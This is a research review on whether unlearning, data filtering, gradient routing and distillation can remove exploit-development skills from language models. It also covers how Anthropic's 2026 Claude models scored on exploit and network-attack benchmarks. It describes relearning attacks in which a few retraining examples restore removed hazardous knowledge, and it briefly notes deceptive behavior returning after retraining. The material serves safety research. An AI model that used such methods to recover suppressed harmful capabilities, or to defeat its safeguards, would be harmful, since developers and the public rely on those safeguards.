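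Resistance may also fail with more training. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tests the removal of a behavior instead of facts. One model with an added defense was deceptive in about 4% of tests after retraining on ten examples, but in about 85% after retraining on 25. The designers of the defenses produced all these newer results, and the record of earlier defenses suggests waiting for outside tests.

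### Weak removal, wide recovery

Removal and recovery can spread to different extents. A recovery version of the transfer ratio, for a model that has unlearned both A and B and then relearned only A, is

$$\text{recovery from } A \text{ to } B = \frac{B_{\text{relearned}} - B_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{relearned}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

In the invented example at the start, the removal ratio from overflow to SQL injection was 0.05. Suppose a developer unlearns both, and each score falls to 30%. Someone then retrains the model on overflows, which raises the overflow score to 68% and the SQL injection score to 64%. The recovery ratio is the 34-point gain on SQL injection divided by the 38-point gain on overflows, or 0.89.

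The same model could show both ratios. The removal ratio depends largely on how much the two skills share, while the recovery ratio depends on how the unlearning blocked them. A method can block two separate skills through a single mechanism because both were in its forget set. So even if a developer has to unlearn each exploit class explicitly, an attacker might recover them all by retraining the model on one.

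The evidence for this asymmetry comes from separate experiments. In biology, the effect of unlearning faded with distance from the target, while retraining on some facts restored most of the accuracy on others. But in Chen and Wang's experiment with private data, both removal and recovery spread almost completely from targeted to untargeted details. Low test scores on nearby subjects may also not capture the full spread. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how much unlearning changed the weights' influence on different texts. After RMU, the change in Llama-3.1-8B was 7.1% for hazardous biology and cyber texts, almost as much (6.0%) for harmless texts from the same fields, and 0.2% for general text.

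A developer may be able to limit how far recovery spreads. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes unlearning in stages, in which the model first forgets one set of knowledge, A, while keeping another, B, and then forgets both. In a small statistical model, relearning B afterward raised accuracy on A by 0.29, while relearning A raised accuracy on B by 0.91. Recovery also spread less when A and B overlapped less. Applied to exploits, this method might suppress overflows and SQL injection separately, so that relearning one restores less of the other, but overflows and use-after-free flaws could be too similar for it to work well.

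Unlearning only one class has a different weakness. If a developer removes overflows but keeps use-after-free flaws and secure coding, the model still knows those neighboring topics, and training it on them might bring overflows back. The retain-set result from Chen, Hsieh and colleagues suggests that this could happen even without an attacker, for example when a company trains the model further on its own code.

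None of these experiments retaught one exploit class and tested another. The cybersecurity results come from multiple-choice questions about facts, and Xiao and colleagues split the facts at random, which probably put facts about the same kinds of attack in both groups. Exploit development is harder to test this way. Deeb and Roger say their method doesn't cover abilities such as coding, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts that don't help with each other. Practice on overflows, for example, may teach a model something new about use-after-free flaws instead of restoring what was removed.

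A test on exploit classes would therefore need a comparison model with similar general ability, trained from the start without material on either class. Suppose retraining on overflows raises the unlearned model's use-after-free score from 30% to 60%, and the same training raises the comparison model's score from 30% to 45%. Only the extra 15 points would suggest that the unlearned model had kept a hidden skill.

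## Does leaving material out of training work better than removing it afterward?

Relearning tests compare an unlearned model with one that was never trained on the material. Data filtering is meant to produce that second kind of model directly. If the filter works, the model has no hidden knowledge for retraining to recover. But developers have to find the material among hundreds of millions of documents, and a model may still infer some of it from the documents that remain.

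### Filtering hazardous biology

The most thorough test so far concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, each with 6.9 billion weights. They first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A text search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. The strong filter deleted all the flagged documents. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase it passed them to a small classifier, which put about half of them back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

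The unfiltered model could answer about half of WMDP's biology questions. In a version of the test where models rated each answer separately and so couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering also lowered scores, but less than rerouting an already trained model did. The researchers found no overall loss in skills unrelated to biology.

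Filtering had a much clearer advantage when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the hazardous documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with defenses added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the rerouting but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

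They also wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, so they could still use facts they had not learned in training. Adding rerouting to a filtered model largely blocked this, but no defense worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

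### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that catches nearly everything hazardous also removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Anthropic reported a milder result, in which filtering with a classifier lowered a medium-sized model's score on a test of harmful capabilities from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. This cut the model's margin above chance by a third, with no significant drop on MMLU, code or prose.

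Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens because hazardous sentences often appear in harmless documents. Either the model reads the flagged tokens without learning to predict them, or a placeholder replaces them. The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens preserved more biology knowledge than filtering documents did.

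After token filtering, the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as unfiltered models trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These comparisons favor token filtering somewhat, because one version of it directly stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens. But the filtered models also scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable drop in biology or other subjects.

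This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove one exploit class and keep its neighbors, but code is harder to filter than medical text. A word such as "diagnosis" marks a passage as medical, while the same few lines of C could come from a tutorial on overflows or from an ordinary program. A token filter would need to classify those lines by how the surrounding text uses them.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) mixed gradient ascent on medical text into training on filtered data. To match an unfiltered model's predictions, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone.

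### Giving the knowledge a removable place

All these filters depend on good labels. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that depends on them less. The model trains on everything, but the training program controls which weights each piece of text can change. Text about the unwanted subject changes a chosen group of weights, and the developer deletes that group after training.

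This can work even when much of the unwanted text is unlabeled, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Labeled examples first build up features in the chosen weights. Those features then help the model predict similar unlabeled text, so the remaining errors are smaller and cause less learning in the other weights. One test aimed to remove children's stories that mentioned forests or trees. When labels were incomplete, routing removed more than filtering did, but it also hurt the model's performance on other stories more.

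Cloud and colleagues also routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", in a model with 0.7 billion weights. At first, deleting the chosen weights harmed the model's performance more on ordinary web text than on hazardous biology. After the researchers repaired the model with a little training on web text and retrained it on two hazardous examples, its average loss per token was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on hazardous biology, compared with 0.032 on web text. The increase on hazardous biology was still 0.171 when the 20 routed tokens were excluded, so the effect had spread beyond those words to related text.

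Selective gradient masking, the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, divides the weights θ into a removable group, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, and the rest, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. It has a different rule for each kind of text:

- For text labeled as unwanted, the program sets the gradient for $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ to zero, so only the removable weights change.
- For text labeled as harmless, it sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero while the model reads, so the model learns to work without those weights.
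- For unlabeled text, all the weights take part and can change.

After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero permanently.

To test the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill. They left some of the Spanish unlabeled and measured

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabeled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

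When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabeled, the model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. Leakage, the ratio of those 965,000 tokens to the 144 million unlabeled ones, was about 0.007. For data filtering it is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but these models are all tiny, and Spanish is unusually easy to tell from English.

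A second, harder experiment tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter dropped articles labeled as biology, and the strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Even the weak filter made the model worse than an unfiltered one at predicting text on those three neighboring subjects, though slightly better on unrelated ones. Gradient masking removed more biology than either filter and preserved the neighboring subjects better than the strict filter did, but it slowed learning of general knowledge by about 5%.

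The table shows how much retraining it took to bring biology back to the level of the unfiltered model.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 |

All three methods that act during training did about seven times as well as RMU, and the differences among them are small. Part of the masked model's resistance may come from its slightly weaker general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance. In the later stages of retraining, the masked model relearned biology about as fast as the weakly filtered one.

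*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control (2026)* adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Training on hazardous text updates only a removable set of experts, and the original experts train on general text with that set absent. This is meant to make the hazardous knowledge already in the original experts fade.

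### Unlearning first, then copying

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) start with a trained model but try not to leave knowledge in its weights. They use distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce another's output probabilities.

A preliminary experiment shows that a student model can closely match the outputs of a model that never learned a skill, yet still relearn that skill quickly if it started from its old weights. The researchers trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical. When they retrained the bilingual model on Korean, it still learned much faster than the English-only model. A student that started with random weights and imitated the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the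 English-only model.

Their method first unlearns the unwanted skill in the ordinary way, then distills the result into a damaged copy of itself:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here *N* is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model the noise replaces. A higher α slows relearning, but the copy needs more training to recover its useful skills. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

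In one of their tests, the model had to lose multiplication and division but keep the closely related skills of addition and subtraction. The best ordinary unlearning method left it with 1.3% accuracy on the skills it was meant to lose and 80% on those it was meant to keep, and distillation then made the removal harder to reverse. So related skills can be separated, at least when the retain set includes the ones to keep. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened to a related skill that was in neither the forget set nor the retain set.

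On WMDP, the method slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity in Gemma-2-2B, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

### From biological facts to exploit skills

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Many of WMDP's biology questions test the first kind of knowledge. A model that isn't trained on the few papers that report a laboratory result has little chance of guessing that result. Exploit development also relies on specific facts, but much of it is reading code, following data through a program and testing ideas. A useful coding assistant needs these skills, so its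 developer can't filter them out.

Barez and colleagues generalize this. They say that knowledge often consists of separate facts, while a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different subjects. A developer can remove the hazardous pieces but has to keep the harmless ones, and a model that reasons well enough may combine those to rebuild the capability, possibly by a different route. A test that checks only whether the model can reproduce the removed material would miss this.

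In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues think that also removing the harmless pieces would go too far. Their example is a developer who removes all of high school chemistry so that a model can't derive anything dangerous from it.

Barez and colleagues don't test whether a model can rebuild exploits in this way. Related evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents, so a model can learn from very little leftover material. But they found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. The two findings are compatible because they mostly measured how well a model predicts medical text. A large model could be bad at predicting text about exploits but still work out an exploit over many steps of reasoning. The models in these filtering experiments, with at most 6.9 billion weights,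 are too small to show whether a frontier model could do this.

Two other differences make it harder for filtering to work on exploits than on biology. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of retraining costs little, and they expect good data to be the main obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. In software security, much of the data is already public, including the vulnerability datasets that Li and Bui combined. A model can also often run a program and learn from the result, but it can't run a laboratory experiment to answer a biology question. Together with the finding about abstracts in the prompt, this suggests that filtering would give less protection when a model can search the web and run code.

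A programming skill removed after training can be easy to restore. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl while preserving its Python and Bash, and tested the model by running the programs it wrote. When they applied RMU to one layer, all five runs removed at least half of the Perl performance without exceeding the limits for other damage. But training on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost.

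Changing all 36 layers was less selective. In one run, the share of successful Perl attempts fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, so it was hard to stop at the right moment. In another group of five runs, three exceeded the limit for damage to Bash before they reached the target for Perl. Proud and Fram then added Bash to the retain set and tried five more runs, and all five exceeded the Bash limit first. This shows that putting a neighboring skill in the retain set may not be enough to protect it. It doesn't prove that adding Bash made the results worse, because the two groups were run separately.

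### How much security knowledge does safe code need?

The case for filtering is stronger if offensive material is largely separate from what programmers need. The LessWrong forum post *on excluding dangerous information from training*, by a writer with a background in cybersecurity, proposes leaving out reports of particular vulnerabilities, information about vulnerability types, attack techniques, hacking tools and descriptions of the defenses that attackers have to overcome. It argues that this material is narrow and self-contained, so the model would lose little else, and that security professionals could use specialized models.

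A commenter objected that a model without security knowledge would write insecure code. People would put some of that code on the internet without careful review, and attackers could take over the machines running it. The model might not detect this gap in its knowledge. Warnings wouldn't help, because users in a hurry would ignore them.

The author replied that writing safe code requires quite different knowledge from attacking it. Programmers should know common vulnerabilities and how to avoid them, and the author agreed that this material should probably stay in the training data. But the compiler and operating system apply defenses such as unpredictable memory addresses automatically, so most programmers never deal with them. Techniques for defeating those defenses are even less relevant to their work, as are the details of particular flaws from recent years.

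This is persuasive for most exploit development, though people who build compilers and operating systems need to understand the defenses and how attackers defeat them. The concession about common vulnerabilities matters more, because it puts back a category that the post proposed excluding and that is central to finding vulnerabilities. A model trained on the remaining data would probably still recognize an overflow but be less able to turn it into an attack.

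The effect on neighboring classes would then depend on which attacks use the omitted material. Leaving out material on how to defeat memory defenses should weaken both overflow and use-after-free exploits but hardly affect SQL injection. That would limit both memory classes without doing much harm to secure coding, which is roughly what a developer would want.

The post also assumes that models learn slowly from examples, so a filter could miss a fair amount of material and still work. According to the post, a capable agent could look up the missing information or invent the techniques itself, but probably not until further in the future. Agents now routinely search the web, so leaving information out of training no longer does much to keep them from finding it. It is less clear whether they could invent the techniques without such training, because the models that have found new flaws in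 real systems presumably had security material in their training data.

### Leaving out security papers

The dispute calls for an experiment that filters security material and then measures both attack skills and secure coding. The closest is Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, who trained models with 800 million weights. The main training data contained web text, code and general scientific papers. There were also four special subjects, with about 40 million tokens each: cybersecurity papers, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The researchers compared filtering with their own form of gradient routing, in which each subject has a small module that they can switch on or off:

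$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the activations entering and leaving a layer's modules, $E_i$ is module *i*, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The main module is always on. One training run can therefore produce both a model that has cybersecurity knowledge, for approved users, and one that lacks it, for everyone else, while filtering requires a new run for each version.

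Each model's score was its *compute ratio*, the share of its training that an unfiltered model needed to predict the same text equally well. A perfect result would be 1 for subjects to keep and 0 for subjects to remove. Filtered models averaged 0.99 on the main data. The removable modules performed about as well as filtering, on both kept and removed subjects. Unlearning after training looked good at first, but retraining on about half a million tokens mostly reversed the unlearning.

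Labels again made a large difference. When the researchers labeled only half of the data, filtering had little effect. The filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lose, compared with 0.60 for the modules. With complete labels, both methods removed more as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

Even a complete filter doesn't bring the ratio to zero, because a model learns some of what it needs from other text. In a separate test on children's stories, a model that had seen no stories about deadlines still reached a ratio of 0.65 on that topic. Much of this probably comes from knowing ordinary English. For a model that can program, the equivalent would include general coding skill, which is much more useful to an attacker than ordinary English.

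The experiment shows that a developer can leave out security papers and keep a model's predictions of code and general text almost intact. But predicting papers is very different from attacking software, and the main results are averages over all four subjects. Roland and colleagues also warn that perhaps no method can separate skills that overlap substantially. They didn't filter one exploit class and test another, or check whether the filtered models wrote less secure code. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a developer leaves out practice on cyber tasks, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.

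## What happened when a developer left cyber training out of a frontier model?

In 2026 Anthropic released several models whose cyber skills it had tried to reduce, or at least had not tried to build. These models are far more capable than those in the filtering experiments, and their tests involve attacking real software instead of predicting papers.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16. Earlier that month it had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking skills, which it withheld from the public. Bathgate reported in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that Anthropic used new techniques to "differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them more than the model's other abilities. Anthropic didn't publish the method, which could have been unlearning, data filtering or less practice on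 cyber tasks.

It is unclear how well this worked. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged Opus 4.7 more capable than Opus 4.6 in general but similar on cyber tasks, as one would expect if the effort had canceled out the usual gains from a better model. But on a test of exploiting the Firefox browser, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 made at least partial progress in 35.2% of trials. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the results for Mythos Preview, gives a figure of 15.2% for Opus 4.6 in an earlier run. Anthropic has not published a comparison of Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the effort, which would be needed to isolate the effect.

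Opus 4.8 followed on May 28 and Opus 5 on July 24. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company "intentionally avoided training" both models on cyber tasks. The cyber section of Opus 4.8's system card had not mentioned this. Anthropic also describes Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, as not optimized for cyber work.

"Cyber tasks" probably means practice, such as exercises that reward a model for successfully attacking a test system. Anthropic doesn't claim to have removed writing about security from the training data, which includes public web pages, so Opus 5 has presumably read a great deal about buffer overflows. It must also have had plenty of practice at programming, which involves finding and fixing bugs. Anthropic left out much less than it would have by filtering out security material.

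The natural comparison is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to vetted partners in June. It has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. In its summary of how it trained the two models, Anthropic doesn't say whether the training included cyber tasks.

### Four tests and how much of the gap closed

Anthropic ran Opus 5 on several tests of hacking skill with its safeguards off, so the scores reflect what the model itself can do. Four of them allow a direct comparison with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5:

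- **OSS-Fuzz** takes its name from a Google project that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to make them crash. The model gets one of about 830 places to start testing, spread over 228 projects, and no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for a memory-safety crash and more as it gains control over the program, up to 1.0 for redirecting what the program does next.
- **Firefox 147** starts from 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in that version of the browser. The model has to turn one into an exploit against the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the browser's usual outer defenses. A full exploit scores 1.0, and control of a register (a small storage slot in the processor) scores 0.5. Each model gets 250 trials.
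- **ExploitBench** covers 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, and scores a point for each of 16 steps toward a complete exploit. There are 410 runs, and in half of them the test software tells the model to continue if it gives up early.
- **CyScenarioBench**, from the security company Irregular, simulates attacks with many stages on networks that have monitoring software and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

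One way to summarize the results is to calculate how much of the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 Opus 5 covered:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{Opus 5} - \text{Opus 4.8}}{\text{Mythos 5} - \text{Opus 4.8}}$$

The table gives the scores that Anthropic published, with this share in the last column.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: any success, % of targets | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 99% |
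| OSS-Fuzz: top score, number of targets | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147: at least partial success, % of trials | 68.8 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 87% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits, % of trials | 8.8 | 52.4 | 88.4 | 55% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: solve rate, % | 24.4 | 33.7 | 47.0 | 41% |

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but clearly worse at exploiting them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* says the company presents this as deliberate. If so, leaving out cyber training limited exploit development but largely preserved vulnerability finding, which is close to what defenders want. Epoch AI had already warned against treating the two skills as one when judging Mythos Preview.

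Exploit development still improved greatly without that training, even if Anthropic hoped that leaving it out would keep the ability low. In the eight weeks between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99, and full exploits of Firefox became six times as common.

### Is the gap between finding and exploiting real?

The near-tie on OSS-Fuzz may reflect the limits of the test. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview had some success on 76.7% of the targets, and Mythos 5 later reached 80.0%. Mythos 5.1, a stronger model released in September, scored 78.7%, according to Anthropic. With about 830 targets, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone. Four models have scored between 77% and 80%, although they differ considerably in exploit development. Perhaps the remaining targets are nearly impossible in this format. A harder test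 might show that Mythos 5 is still better than Opus 5 at finding flaws.

The top scores on OSS-Fuzz have the opposite problem, because they are rare. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were equally good, their 17 successes would still split at least as unevenly as 4 to 13 about 5% of the time. The split is suggestive but wouldn't settle much without the other tests.

The Firefox result is harder to dismiss, but it measures exploit development rather than vulnerability finding. The test gives the model crashes that another model has already found, so even a partial success is a step toward an exploit. Anthropic nonetheless cites Opus 5's partial successes as evidence that it finds flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5. Among attempts in which the model made some progress, Opus 4.8 produced a finished exploit in 13%, Opus 5 in 60%, and Mythos 5 in 98%.

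This could still mean only that finishing an exploit is harder than starting one. Two models can tie on easy tasks and differ on hard ones even if both kinds of task depend on a single general ability. A simple model from educational testing makes that idea precise:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. If one ability explained performance on every task, a better model's odds of success would be higher by the same factor on easy and hard tasks.

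On Firefox, Mythos 5's odds of success are 1.3 times Opus 5's when partial success counts and 6.9 times when only full exploits count. For Opus 5 over Opus 4.8, the factors are 3.1 and 11.4. The two factors differ in each comparison, so a single ability that multiplies both odds equally doesn't seem to explain the results. Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 5 is more concentrated in finishing exploits than Opus 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, which is some evidence that Mythos 5 has something specific to exploitation that Opus 5 lacks.

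The 250 Firefox trials are far from independent, because a model can switch from the crash it started with to an easier one. Most of Mythos Preview's full exploits relied on two bugs. According to *Firefox 147*, removing those two left its rate of partial or full success at 85.2% but cut its rate of full exploits to 4.4%. In a later run with all the bugs included, Anthropic found full exploits in 70.8% of trials. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could therefore come largely from how reliably each model exploits a couple of bugs. Anthropic gives no figures for Opus 5 without the easiest bugs.

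Opus 5 is much closer to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which spreads its runs evenly over 41 flaws. In the runs with extra encouragement, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 of the 16 steps, compared with 10.80 for Mythos 5 and 5.56 for Opus 4.8. The patch shows the model where the flaw is, which may help Opus 5 more than Mythos 5.

The time limit may matter as well. ExploitGym is a set of 869 real vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each one, models get an input that triggers the flaw and must produce a working exploit. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with a limit of two hours per task but fell behind with six. So Opus 5 may be about as good at the quicker exploits but lack whatever lets Mythos 5 make use of four more hours. Each model judged for itself whether its exploits had used the intended flaw, which weakens these results.

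Together, the tests support a real but modest gap in exploit development. Its size varies by test, from 31% to 75% of the distance closed.

### Attacks on whole networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks. The attacker starts inside the network and has to move from machine to machine to reach a goal, such as stealing data. The institute judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small company networks with weak security, according to findings reproduced in Anthropic's system card.

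On the first network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, similar to the two Mythos models' results. The second network is similar but has basic defenses, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed the attack on it. Opus 5 got further than any other model, to step 22 of 23, but on average completed fewer steps than the Mythos models.

The third network simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 got further on average than Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 unexpectedly did worse here than its predecessor, but rankings based on a few long attempts can be unreliable.

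These attacks require different skills than the exploit tests do. The institute builds its networks around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker who finds a reused password doesn't need to corrupt a program's memory. Planning, persistence and knowledge of ordinary system administration matter more, and Opus 5 could have learned all three from general training. Nobody defends the networks, so they don't test whether a model can avoid detection.

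CyScenarioBench also involves long attacks, but Opus 5 closed only 41% of the gap there. Its scenarios include defensive monitoring that responds to the attacker, which may explain some of the difference. But the benchmark has only nine challenges, so two or three unusual ones could also be responsible. It is too early to conclude that leaving out cyber training affects exploits but not network attacks.

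### Cyber skill as a by-product

Anthropic thinks Opus 5's cyber skills probably come from general improvements in capability. The best evidence comes from the three models that it says it did not aim at cyber work. Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 produced 2 and Opus 5 produced 99. On CyScenarioBench they solved 3.3%, 24.4% and 33.7%. If practice on cyber tasks were essential, all three should have scored low.

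By July, Opus 5 had matched Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April, on one exploit test, ExploitBench. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 steps with encouragement and 9.62 without, while Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 and 9.55. Opus 5 still trailed Mythos Preview on full exploits of Firefox and top scores on OSS-Fuzz.

Finding vulnerabilities is the skill one would most expect a model to learn from general training, because fixing ordinary bugs takes much the same work. Getting around memory defenses has no close counterpart in ordinary programming. This could explain why Opus 5 closed almost the whole gap in vulnerability finding but less of the gap in exploit development.

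It is much harder to say whether leaving out cyber training caused the remaining gap. One argument that it did is that Opus 5 isn't behind Mythos 5 in general. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering, and scored three times as high as the next-best model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. If exploit development depended only on general ability, a model with those results should probably have kept up with Mythos 5.

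But Anthropic also ranks Opus 5 below Mythos 5 in biology research, and it doesn't mention leaving biology out of training. Whatever puts Mythos 5 ahead in biology may also help it with exploits. For example, Mythos 5 could be a larger model. Its twin, Fable 5, costs twice as much to use as Opus 5, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed Opus 5's size, architecture or training methods. And if Mythos 5 was trained on cyber tasks, its lead shows how much ability that training adds, not how much is removed by leaving it out.

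A proper experiment would train the same model twice, with and without cyber tasks, and compare the two versions on vulnerability finding, exploit development and secure coding. Anthropic could run this experiment, at least on a small model, but it has not published one. Comparing successive Opus models is not an adequate substitute, because each differs from the last in many ways.

Leaving out cyber training also differs from unlearning, because Opus 5 was not trained on a forget set to remove its exploit skills. Its results therefore don't predict how much skill an unlearned model would keep. But they suggest that if a developer unlearns an exploit class and then continues to improve the model, much of the lost skill may return, even if the new training contains no security exercises.

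Models have kept getting better at developing exploits since then. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 98.0% of Firefox trials and 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, and earned 17 top scores on OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained this model on cyber tasks either, so the further improvement could come from targeted training, general ability or both.

### No results for separate exploit classes

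None of these scores shows whether some exploit classes depend more than others on cyber training. OSS-Fuzz awards points for how much control the attacker gains, regardless of whether the flaw is a buffer overflow, a use-after-free or another kind. ExploitGym results could at least be split between browsers and operating systems, but Anthropic reports only totals.

The exploit tests also mostly cover one family of exploits. OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitBench all reward control over a program's memory, and none of them includes SQL injection. Opus 5 might well be as good as Mythos 5 at attacking websites, since programmers build and debug database queries all the time, but these tests couldn't show it.

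Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives separate cyber results for websites, cryptography, memory exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what compiled code does) and networks. The cyber sections for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no such breakdown. With the old categories, researchers could have checked whether a model lagged on memory exploits but not on website attacks. Comparing overflows with use-after-free flaws would need finer categories than any of these cards use.
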